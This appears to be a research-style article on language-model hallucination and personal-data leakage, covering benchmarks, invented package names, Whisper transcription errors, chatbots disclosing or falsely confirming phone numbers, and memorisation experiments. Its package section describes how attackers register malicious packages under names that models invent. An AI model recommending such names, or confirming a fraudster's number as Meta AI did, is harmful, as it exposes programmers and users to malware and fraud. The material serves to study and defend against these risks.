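But lack of knowledge explains only a small part of the gap in wrong answers between gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini. When gpt-oss-120b did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 70% of the time, against 56% for o4-mini. At o4-mini's rate, it would have been wrong on about 39% of all questions. So roughly 3 points of the 13-point gap come from less knowledge and 10 from more guessing. For gpt-oss-20b, less knowledge accounts for most of the gap with o4-mini, about 11 of 17 points.

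On SimpleQA, whose questions are not limited to people, gpt-oss-20b gave wrong answers to 91% of questions, gpt-oss-120b to 78% and o4-mini to 75%. When gpt-oss-20b and o4-mini did not answer correctly, each gave a wrong answer about 98% of the time instead of declining to answer. The gap between those two models on this test is therefore entirely due to o4-mini knowing more of the answers.

OpenAI ran both tests without letting the models browse the web. It says that browsing tends to reduce hallucination because a model can look up what it does not know, but the card gives no PersonQA scores with browsing. The figures therefore best describe a model running offline or without a search tool. For someone like Ilse, a search may find nothing, or find another person with her name. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a model for guessing when the search fails.

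PersonQA probably understates the problem for private individuals, because its questions can only cover published facts. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on his own biography, where he could recognise mistakes that an outsider might miss. One person's biography can't give a general error rate, but anyone could use the method to check what models generate about them.

### Does size or openness explain the gap?

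Tests that count abstentions separately can distinguish a model that knows little from one that guesses too readily. *AA-Omniscience*, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. Models get no search tools and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025).

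Their hallucination rate, unlike OpenAI's, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, much like the last column of the PersonQA table. GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. The 81% can't be compared directly with gpt-oss-120b's 49% on PersonQA because the two rates are defined differently.

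Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with size among the open-weight models, but hallucination rates did not consistently fall. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 scored better overall than some models of similar or larger size. Llama 3.1 405B had a low hallucination rate and scored better overall than newer, generally more capable models such as the open Kimi K2 Thinking and the closed Grok 4 Fast. gpt-oss-120b did badly because it guessed too often. Reliability therefore varied among both open and closed models.

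*KGHaluBench* (2026) offers an even closer comparison, between two open models of similar size. It tests models on people, places and other subjects from a large database of facts, and checks whether each response fits the subject's description. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave a fitting response 38.8% of the time, so by this measure their knowledge was equal. But Llama hallucinated on 30% of questions and abstained on about 31%, while Gemma hallucinated on 58.7% and abstained on less than 3%. The difference probably comes from how their developers trained them to respond, since neither size nor openness can account for one that large.

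The leading closed models have since improved a great deal. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models on *AA-Omniscience* scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. By September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 43, with an accuracy of 67%. If the score still works as it did in 2025, Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to about 24% of all questions, compared with about 31% for Claude 4.1 Opus. Its share of wrong answers was lower because it answered more questions correctly. When Fable 5.1 did not get the right answer, it gave a wrong one roughly 73% of the time, compared with about 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus.

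MiniCPM5-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on the September list, at 1%. A model of that size can store relatively few facts, so it must have left most of the questions unanswered. It would seldom invent a fact about Ilse, but it would also be of little use as a reference work.

Publishing a model's weights does not change the probabilities it computes, so openness cannot cause hallucination by itself. Not all open models are small. According to *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*, Moonshot promised to release the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and ranked third on a general index of capability. But very few people can run a model of that size themselves. Models that fit on a laptop can store fewer facts, and many people run them without search. A closed model of the same size would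 have the same disadvantages if someone ran it offline. No published test isolates the effect of openness, partly because companies seldom disclose the size of their closed models.

A model's hallucination rate on one test also doesn't reliably predict its rate on another. On *KGHaluBench*, gpt-oss-20b declined 56% of questions, more than the closed GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which each declined about half. The same model left about 31% of questions unanswered on PersonQA and only 2% on SimpleQA.

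## What harm do invented and leaked facts do once a model is deployed?

A false or leaked statement does damage when somebody acts on it, and it often hurts someone other than the person who asked for it. Suppose a letting agency runs an open-weight model to summarise applications for flats. The agency is the deployer and its staff are the users. An agent asks about Ilse Varnholt, and the summary invents an unpaid debt. Ilse loses the flat, the agent loses a reliable tenant, and the agency may face a complaint if the mistake is discovered. The agent could have checked the debt, and the agency could have tested the model before relying on it. Ilse had no way to catch the mistake, since she never saw the summary and may not know that the agency uses a model.

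Cases like Ilse's are hard to count because the people affected seldom find out. Researchers have better figures for invented software names and invented speech because they can check each output against a registry or a recording.

### Invented software packages

Programmers build software partly from packages, which are bundles of ready-made code installed from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models that write code often recommend packages, and some of the packages they name do not exist. Trying to install one normally produces an error. But anyone with an email address can upload a package under an unused name, and Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

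An attacker can therefore ask a model ordinary programming questions, note which recommended packages are missing from the registry, and upload malicious code under one of those names. When the model later recommends that name to a programmer who installs the package, the attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer. Checking that the package exists no longer helps, because the attacker has created it. If the code ends up in a product, it may also harm the programmer's employer and its customers.

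In an early experiment, Bar Lanyado uploaded a harmless package under a name that models had repeatedly invented, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months (Willison, *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*). Automated systems also download packages, so nobody knows how many of those downloads came from programmers following a model's advice.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured how often 16 models invent package names. Three were commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 13 were open. Of the models' 2.23 million package recommendations, 440,445 (19.7%) were for packages that did not exist. About half of the prompts were popular questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and Llama 2 70B wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from the install commands in the 576,000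 pieces of code the models generated. They also asked each model which packages its code required and which the original task required. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the package registries' lists of 10 January 2024.

The researchers also reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Recurring names are the useful ones to an attacker, who needs the model to repeat the mistake for somebody else.

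The models in that study date from 2023 and early 2024. In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models, including the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared smaller and larger models from three open families.

| Study | Models | Share of recommended packages that do not exist |
| --- | --- | --- |
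| Spracklen and colleagues | Three commercial models | 5.2% |
| Spracklen and colleagues | 13 open models | 21.7% |
| Churilov | Four closed models | 3.6% to 5.0% |
| Churilov | DeepSeek V3.2 (open) | 4.8% |
| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* | Smaller DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen models | 38% to 48% |
| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* | Larger models from the same families | 18% to 28% |

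Model size and compression may explain part of the large gap between open and closed models in 2024. Most of the open models had 34 billion parameters or fewer, and the researchers ran all of them in compressed form, as a home user might. By 2026 a leading open-weight model did about as well as its closed rivals, but people who run a small model on their own hardware still get many invented names.

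The rates depend heavily on the method, so rows from different studies are only roughly comparable. Spracklen and colleagues got many of their names by asking the models for them, whereas Churilov took names only from the generated code. DeepSeek's smallest coding model had the lowest rate of the open models in the 2024 study, at 13.6%, but the smaller DeepSeek model in the 2026 comparison had a rate of 39.2%.

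Attackers have so far used few of these names. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names Churilov found, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also recommended at least 23 packages that had contained malware before the registries removed them. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that newer models mostly make one-off mistakes, which are less useful to an attacker. But all five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models.

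Churilov estimates that a search for invented names on this scale costs about $1,160 in API fees. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model can also run the search without a provider noticing.

### Invented passages in transcripts

Whisper is an open-weight speech recognition model from OpenAI, and some clinics use it to transcribe consultations. One part processes the sound, and another generates the text token by token, using the sound and the words so far. Like a chatbot, Whisper can produce a fluent sentence that has no basis in its input.

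In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips through Whisper. The clips came from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) recounts that about 1% of the transcripts, or roughly 130, contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these inventions, 38%, or roughly 50, were obviously harmful because they described violence, made false associations or implied false authority.

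*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports a higher rate of hallucinated transcripts in recordings with long pauses. People with aphasia often pause to find a word, so a tool that works well on average may fail the patients who have the most trouble explaining themselves again.

The 1% rate is also per clip, and a consultation may be as long as many clips. If each consultation were as long as 30 clips, each with an independent 1% risk, about a quarter of the transcripts would contain an invention. This is only an illustration, since the real risk depends on the speaker, the room and the version of Whisper.

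Suppose Ilse pauses while describing a headache, and the transcription model adds a sentence about a drug she has never taken. Her doctor, who uses the model, may notice the error that afternoon. A different doctor who reads the record a year later has no reason to doubt it, and nobody can check it if the clinic has deleted the recording. Ilse may get the wrong treatment because of a model she did not choose.

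Later work has focused on audio without speech, where the correct transcript is blank. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts* cites a test in which Whisper large-v3, a later version, produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of 86.9% for the same version on a different set of sounds. They reduced this to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal signals as it ran, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that fine-tuning reduced the problem by more than 80% without a loss of accuracy.

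Other speech models have the same problem. In a test by *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three of them, including Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, produced text for 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise. The study's own system did so for 4.5%. These results don't change the 1% figure, because consultations are mostly speech. But consultations also contain silences and background noise, so the fixes should help a clinic that installs them.

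### What mistakes cost deployers and bystanders

Invented facts tend to harm deployers when a client or the public discovers them. In October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of the price of a $440,000 report for the Australian government. Willison notes that the report contained several errors and that Deloitte admitted using generative AI to help produce it. South Africa's government used AI to write a policy on AI, then had to withdraw it because it cited sources that do not exist, according to a May 2026 post on the technology blog Techdirt. An organisation can at least correct its document, but users with little money may not get a second chance. Willison also quotes Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, on people who cannot afford a lawyer, rely on free or cheap AI tools, and damage their own cases in court.

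The people and organisations that a text describes have the least control. In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that a website called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in two months. The EFF tried to contact the site and got no answer. According to the EFF's account on Techdirt, the site then published an article quoting a fictional executive director. The EFF suspects AI but has not proved that a model wrote the articles. False accusations about real people, like the one Gemma generated about Marsha Blackburn, can do far more damage, and some people accused by chatbots have sued for defamation.

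### Telephone numbers and addresses

The following cases of disclosed or falsely confirmed personal details all involve hosted products, but at least two of those products ran on open-weight models.

| What the assistant did | Product | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave out a journalist's number as its own | Meta AI, hosted | Memory |
| Gave a private person's number as a rail company's | Meta AI, hosted | Unclear |
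| Confirmed a fraudster's number as Facebook support | Meta AI, hosted, running on open-weight Llama 3 | Invention |
| Gave a reporter's old number and address | ChatGPT, hosted | Search |
| Gave an engineer's number to customers of pharmacies and shops | Gemini and ChatGPT, hosted | Search or memory |
| Exposed personal details of social media users | Weibo's search, hosted, running on open-weight DeepSeek-R1 | Search |

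A leak from somebody's private copy is unlikely to reach a newspaper, so the lack of reported cases from downloaded copies does not mean they are safer.

The journalist was Rob Price of Business Insider. Futurism reports that people in several South American countries began contacting Price, believing he was Meta AI, because the assistant had told them to save his work number and add it to WhatsApp groups. Price had included the number in about 300 articles that mentioned Facebook, to invite tips from readers. Meta said it had trained Meta AI on public information from the web. The model had probably memorised the number and attached it to a false claim, much as in the earlier example of Erik Varnholt's address. The messages stopped after Price contacted Meta. If Meta fixed this with a filter, any related Llama weights people have downloaded may still encode the number.

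The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a British user who asked for a train company's contact details and received a private individual's number. The model may have memorised the number, or it may equally have generated a plausible one that happened to be in use, since many possible telephone numbers belong to somebody. In both cases, the owner is exposed to unwanted calls.

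Coincidence is much less likely in the Spanish engineer's case. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reported that he had received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months. Two companies' assistants had given out his number, which suggests that both got it from the same page, through search or training.

In the fraud case, the user was the victim. A Canadian searched the web for a Facebook helpline, found a suspicious number and asked Meta AI whether it was genuine. The assistant said it was, although Meta offers no telephone support, according to heise online's *Meta AI directs Facebook users to fraudsters*. The number came from the user's prompt, and the model invented only the confirmation. Willison (2024) treats the case as a warning to any company that puts its name on a chatbot, since customers will take the answer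 as the company's own.

ChatGPT disclosed a reporter's details that it seems to have found through a web search. Novak (2026), in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, asked five assistants for his phone number. ChatGPT gave him one he had used for many years, then a former address. Both appeared in a PDF of a government records request he made in 2016. When he asked for another number in California, ChatGPT gave him one belonging to a different man with the same name. The other four assistants, Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini, declined to give him a number.

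Weibo, a Chinese social network, used DeepSeek-R1 to summarise its users' posts in search results. According to Mireshghallah and Li's *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, people discovered in April 2025 that searching for a user's ID could expose personal details. Some suspected that the summaries also drew on private posts. The details came from posts Weibo supplied to the model, so a closed model used the same way could also have exposed them.

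### One flaw in many products

Every copy of a model's weights computes essentially the same probabilities for the same prompt. Suppose 2% of an open-weight model's answers about Ilse's career falsely mention a fraud conviction, and thirty companies use the model in products for recruitment, tenant checks and local news. If each product answers a hundred such questions, about sixty answers will mention the conviction. The actual number would vary because companies add their own instructions, search tools and fine-tuning. But the claim can appear in all thirty products even if no company introduces an error of its own.

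People can also mistake repetition for confirmation. An employer who sees the conviction in two products may take the second as independent evidence, unaware that both run the same weights. Checking with an unrelated model is better, because in the test by Spracklen and colleagues, 81% of the distinct invented package names each came from only one model. Agreement between unrelated models is still weak evidence, as the 104 names in Churilov's study show. Churilov suggests that similar training text may lead different models to the same wrong name.

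Flaws can also pass into new models. The developers of Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper trained them on Whisper's transcripts, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* warns that this can spread Whisper's defects. However, *Calm-Whisper* cites evidence that Distil-Whisper invents less than Whisper does on long recordings.

### The objection that the data were already public

Much of the personal data in these cases was on the web before any model gave it out. Novak recalls that American cities once delivered a book of names, addresses and telephone numbers to every home, and people considered it normal. Mireshghallah and Li similarly argue that word-for-word leakage from a model's first round of training is an overrated threat, because the text is mostly public and models seldom reproduce passages that appeared only a few times. But they worry about fine-tuning, which often uses private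 data such as customers' messages.

A fair objection to treating every memorised telephone number as a leaked secret is that some were already public. Price's number was in about 300 articles, so anyone who wanted it could have found it. Novak asked Gemini who owned the number he gives out freely as a journalist, and he was not troubled when it correctly named him.

But "public" material includes things nobody meant to publish. Mireshghallah and Li cite a web archive, used by several developers for training, that contained about 12,000 working passwords and access keys. Novak's old address was also public, in an obscure PDF. Finding it there would have required knowing that the document existed or searching patiently, while getting it from ChatGPT took only a name and a question. According to Mireshghallah and Li, AI tools can now gather scattered details about someone for less than a dollar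 per task. A writer at the US privacy group EPIC found that Gemini refused to provide a home address but, by the second question, gave instructions for locating a person. The effort of searching used to protect people whose details were technically available, and these tools remove much of that effort.

Moving information to a new setting can do harm even when the information is already public. Mireshghallah and Li draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by who sends it, whom it is about, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. Price published his number so that readers could send him tips, but Meta AI gave it to people who wanted to talk to a chatbot, and he got their messages. The recipients and the purpose had changed. The objection that the information was already public has even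 less force when the assistant gives a public number for the wrong company or person, because the link between them was never public.

More of this added harm comes from search than from what the model has memorised. A model run offline cannot search old PDFs, and what it has memorised is probably what its training text repeated most. Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers focus too heavily on leaked training data. Of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy, 48.4% dealt with such leaks and only 0.2% with the gathering of scattered public details.

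But an address that a model has memorised is harder to remove than one on a web page. If a former partner begins to stalk Ilse, her firm can remove her work address from its website within a day, and search engines will eventually drop the old page, but downloaded copies of the weights will still contain the address.

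## How does personal data get into a model's weights, and what makes it stay?

Personal data gets into a model's weights through the training text, most of which comes from the web. A deployer may later add private records by fine-tuning. A model memorises only some of what it is trained on. A detail such as an address is more likely to stay in the weights if it appears often in the training text, if it appears late in training, or if the model is large.

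### Personal data in web training sets

Many training sets start from the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages in bulk. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited one such set, DataComp CommonPool, which pairs 12.8 billion images with captions. They downloaded a random 0.1% of the set, used software to search that sample for personal data, and checked the matches by hand.

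The researchers found passports, driving licences, credit cards and US social security numbers. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and medical condition. A search for résumés produced 3,634 images that could still be downloaded. Of these, 805 showed a legible document that was not obviously fake, and the researchers could match 168 to a real person's online profile or to news coverage. That implies at least 136,000 résumés of identifiable people in the whole set. Of the 168 matched résumés, 112 gave a postal address, and some included details of other people, such as children's dates of birth.

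The creators of CommonPool tried to protect people by blurring faces. Hong and colleagues estimate that the blurring tool missed at least 100 million images of real faces, though most of the faces were very small.

Developers use CommonPool to train models that work with images, so these figures do not measure how much personal data a language model's training text contains. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched text collections for contact details and found 7.6 million email addresses and 19.7 million telephone numbers in C4, a widely used set of cleaned-up web text. Manual checks suggested that 99% of the email matches and 92% of the telephone matches were genuine. C4 has about 172 billion tokens, so an email address or telephone number appears about once every 6,300 tokens, or roughly every ten printed pages.

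Some newer training sets remove some personal data. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a 15-trillion-token set whose creators anonymised email addresses and public IP addresses before release, but left in names, home addresses and telephone numbers. *Dolma* (2024) describes a 3-trillion-token set whose creators searched for email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. They masked these details on pages with five or fewer (about 0.02% of the web documents) and deleted pages with six or more (about 0.001%). Those shares are surprisingly small given how many contact details C4 contains, so the search rules may have missed a lot.

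Taking a page down does not remove its text from a training set that already includes it. All the image links in the CommonPool sample worked when the creators compiled the set, but two years later, by April 2025, 21.4% of them had stopped working. The captions were still in the set. If Ilse Varnholt's firm deletes her staff page, a developer who downloaded the text earlier can still train on it.

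A page that stays online can also enter a training set many times. FineWeb combines 96 Common Crawl snapshots, and its pipeline removes duplicates within each snapshot but not between them, so an unchanged staff page could appear up to 96 times.

### The Hubble experiment

Counting the addresses in a training set does not show which of them a model will memorise. Comparing text that appears often with text that appears rarely may not isolate the effect of repetition, because the two may differ in other ways. For example, a sentence that many websites repeat may also be simpler and easier to predict.

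Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing how often each test document would appear. They trained models in pairs, one on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with extra documents inserted. The main set has eight models, with one pair for each combination of size (1 billion or 8 billion parameters) and corpus (100 billion or 500 billion tokens).

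The inserted documents included book passages, chats, test questions and short biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a name, nationality, birthplace, date of birth, university, occupation, email address and long identification code. To add some natural text, the researchers also inserted the opening sentences of real cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

Each biography appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data. Those with zero copies serve as matched controls, because they are the same kind of text but were not used in training. Wei and colleagues removed web pages that already contained the inserted text, so that the copy counts would be accurate. The insertions together made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. To check that the kinds of inserted document did not affect one another, the researchers trained three more models,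 each with only one kind inserted, and got much the same results.

### Repetition, model size and corpus size

This table shows how well the models' probabilities separate inserted biographies from the controls. The score is the share of random pairs, each with one inserted biography and one control, in which the model gives the inserted biography the higher probability, adjusted for length. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. All three models were trained on 500 billion tokens.

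| Copies in the training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters, no biographies inserted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

A single copy left almost no trace in either model. With 16 copies, the larger model's probabilities separated the biographies well, while the smaller model needed 64 copies to do as well. The last column stays close to 0.5 because that model never processed any of the biographies. These scores show that the training text affected the model, but not that anyone could get the model to output the details.

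When Wei and colleagues spread the same number of copies through 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less on nearly every test. They conclude that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus, and they recommend diluting sensitive data with more text. But dilution works only if the extra text does not contain more copies of the same data. Another year of web snapshots, for example, may include more copies of Ilse's staff page.

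In the smaller corpus, 16 copies is one for every 6.25 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the same frequency would require 2,400 copies. Ilse's page would fall far short even if it appeared in all 96 FineWeb snapshots. The journalist Rob Price's telephone number was in about 300 articles, so it would reach 2,400 copies if each article appeared in eight snapshots. These figures are rough because Wei and colleagues did not test a corpus of that size, and the larger Llama models probably need fewer copies than an 8-billion-parameter model does.

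### When the data appears in training

The timing of the copies matters too. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, inserting the documents during only one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, no test showed that the finished model had memorised them. When they came in the last quarter, the model memorised more than one trained on the same copies spread throughout training.

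In versions of the models saved at different points in training, memorisation of passages with 256 copies rose while the models were still training on the copies, peaked after the last one, and then declined. It declined because later training adjusts the weights to predict other text better, which gradually weakens what the model learned about the passage.

Wei and colleagues therefore recommend putting sensitive data early in training. To do this, a developer must know which documents are sensitive, and could delete many of them instead. Early placement is more useful for text the developer wants to keep, such as court judgments that contain both legal reasoning and people's names. It would do little for a telephone number that a search has missed, because copies will appear throughout training.

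The decline also stops when training stops, so it does nothing about an address that the weights still encode on release.

### What the questioner already knows

A model may encode a detail but not reveal it in response to a particular question. Suppose someone wants to know which university Ilse, the subject of one of the biographies, went to. That person might know everything else in the biography, only her name and nationality, or only her name. Wei and colleagues tested all three cases. In some tests the model had to generate the missing detail. In others the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to ten possible answers, so random guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

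When the prompt included the most background information, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus was right almost 100% of the time after only 16 copies. Accuracy fell sharply when the prompt contained only the name. It was also lower when the model had to generate the answer rather than choose it from a list. The people most able to extract the rest of Ilse's biography are therefore those who already know most of it, such as a former colleague or partner.

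The results also varied between kinds of detail:

- Email addresses were easy to extract, even with little background information. In one test, the wrong options closely resembled the right address, and the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger corpus still chose correctly for 86% of the most heavily repeated biographies.
- The model could complete identification codes when the prompt contained the rest of the biography. Given only the name, it continued with a generic sentence.
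- Occupations were hard to pick out from a name and nationality. Accuracy stayed below 50%, while it was nearly perfect for other details in heavily repeated biographies.

Some of the correct answers were guesses from a pattern, as with Ilse's email address. Models that had never processed the biographies could sometimes generate a person's nationality from the name alone. A correct identification code is much stronger evidence of memorisation.

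The chats tested whether a model could connect a person with facts that the training text only implied. Each speaker had a short persona, such as a dancer who dislikes country music, but only the conversation went into the training text. Given a username, the models were barely better than chance at choosing the right persona out of ten. Given a persona, the larger model did better, choosing the right username 34% of the time for chats with 64 copies, compared with the 10% expected from chance.

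### Facts repeated in different words

The web rarely repeats a person's details in the same words. Ilse might appear in a conference programme, on a staff page and in a local news story. To imitate this variety, Wei and colleagues used another AI model to rewrite the biographies. A biography due to appear 64 times appeared in 64 differently worded versions, all with the same facts.

When the prompt contained everything except the detail being tested, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on varied versions chose correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. But when the prompt contained only the name, the model trained on varied versions did better for heavily repeated biographies. Wei and colleagues suggest that varied wording teaches the model the facts themselves, while exact copies teach it a particular string of words. The smaller model, however,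 could not generate the details at all after training on varied versions.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text from a training set, would leave all 64 versions in place if it removed only identical pages. Those versions make it easier for a stranger to learn about someone from the name alone.

### How far the results apply to larger models

The Hubble models are small by current standards. The largest has 8 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Llama 3.1 70B, and was trained on 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth as many as Llama 3. Even so, the experiment took about 200,000 hours of computing on data-centre chips. The timing tests used only the 1-billion-parameter model and the smaller corpus, so there is less evidence for the effect of timing than for the effect of repetition.

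The invented biographies also share a single template, so they are more uniform than real web pages. However, the researchers used simple prompts and describe their results as a lower bound. A more determined attempt might have extracted identification codes from a name alone. Repetition and model size had effects in the same direction as in earlier work that Wei and colleagues cite, but the number of copies at which a model starts to memorise will differ for other models.

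### Why fine-tuning is different

The private records that a company adds by fine-tuning come at the end of training, which was the worst position for sensitive text in the Hubble tests. Each record is also a much larger share of the data. A biography with 16 copies appeared in about one of every 3 million training sequences in the smaller Hubble corpus, while a record in a fine-tuning set might be one of only 80,000. Deployers also usually run the whole set through the model several times.

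However, fine-tuning adjusts the weights far fewer times than pretraining, the first and longest round of training. Many deployers also use LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. The number of copies that matters in pretraining therefore cannot be applied directly to fine-tuning.

### Repeated contact details in fine-tuning data

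Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured the effect of repetition in fine-tuning. They used LoRA to fine-tune four small open models on 75,000 examples of ordinary tasks plus 800 canaries, which are strings planted in training data to test whether a model memorises them. The canaries were email addresses and telephone numbers, each appearing 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times.

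The researchers then gave each model the text that had come before an address or number and checked whether the output contained it. The table shows the share of canaries they extracted with greedy decoding, averaged over three training runs:

| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.8% | 9.1% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
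| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 0.2% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

Each column contains different canaries, so some groups may simply have been easier to memorise. To test this, Noor and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B with the same 50 canaries at five levels of repetition. Extraction rose from 0% with one copy to 36% with five, 90% with ten and 98% with fifty, which is good evidence that repetition caused the increase.

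The differences between the models are less certain because they depend on the training settings. All four models in the table used the same learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment to the weights is, and the same number of passes through the data. In a broader test, Noor and colleagues gave each model the settings that produced the best results on its tasks. Gemma 3 1B then output 94% of the canaries with ten copies, compared with 1% in the table. It output 30% of those with a single copy, though this varied widely between runs. VaultGemma's rate at ten copies rose from 0% to 96%. Deployers usually choose settings for good performance, so the table probably makes these two models look safer than they would be in practice.

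Google pretrained VaultGemma with differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can change the model. That limit applied only to the pretraining text, so it did not protect the addresses added later. Fine-tuning with differential privacy prevented extraction from all four models in these tests, with some loss of accuracy.

The experiment made extraction fairly easy. The models had been trained to give the planted addresses as answers, and one of their ordinary tasks was to list the personal data in a passage. The tester also knew the exact words that came before each address. By contrast, a company that fine-tunes a model to sort customer emails would not normally train it to output customers' telephone numbers.

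### Names in hospital records

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues studied the more common situation, in which personal data appears in the text a model processes but not in the answers it learns to give. One of their data sets contained 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital. They fine-tuned seven models to write each patient's follow-up plan, a task for which names are irrelevant.

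They then gave each model the 50 tokens that came before a name in the records and checked whether it continued with the right one. In an easier version of the test, the prompt also included the name's first letter. The table gives the number of correct names under greedy decoding, including repeats of the same name:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Before, with first letter | After, with first letter |
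| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 1 | 25 | 91 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 6 | 40 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 8 | 83 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4 | 3 | 16 | 21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12 | 19 | 38 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51 | 40 | 90 | 70 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3 | 7 | 15 | 47 |

The correct answers in this table from before fine-tuning were probably guesses, for example of common German names or of a name already in the prompt. The hospital's records were private, so the original models had presumably never processed them. Szep and colleagues take the higher counts for larger models as a sign that size increases memorisation, but better guessing could explain them just as well.

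With the first letter supplied, the count rose after fine-tuning for the four smallest models, all with 3 billion parameters or fewer, and fell for the three largest. The biggest rise was from 25 to 91, but both totals cover only 15 different names. When the researchers repeated the training, the average after fine-tuning was about 46, with large differences between runs.

Fine-tuning raised the probability of the correct names, even when the models did not output those names. Some of that increase may come from learning the style of the records. After training on biographies written from a template, the Hubble models also assigned higher probabilities to unseen biographies with the same template.

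*TRAP* (2026) can separate the two effects because it splits each data set in half and fine-tunes one model on each half. Each model then serves as a control for the other. If Ilse's record is in the first half and only the first model gives her details an unusually high probability, style cannot be the reason, since both models have learned it.

### Does repetition predict what a fine-tuned model memorises?

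Szep and colleagues found that the number of times a name appeared in the discharge summaries explained less than 24% of the variation in how often Llama 3.2 1B output it. On average, each additional extraction of a name took about 21 more appearances. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold.

This result does not necessarily contradict the sharp effect of repetition that Noor and colleagues found, because the two studies asked different questions. Noor and colleagues changed the number of copies and kept other things as similar as they could. In the hospital records, frequent names also differed from rare ones in where they appeared and how useful they were for the task. Szep and colleagues also counted a name as extracted if the model output it in response to a prompt about somebody else,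 so some of their matches may have been chance. Together, the results suggest that adding copies of a record makes a model more likely to memorise it, but that the number of copies is a poor guide to which records in a real data set are most at risk.
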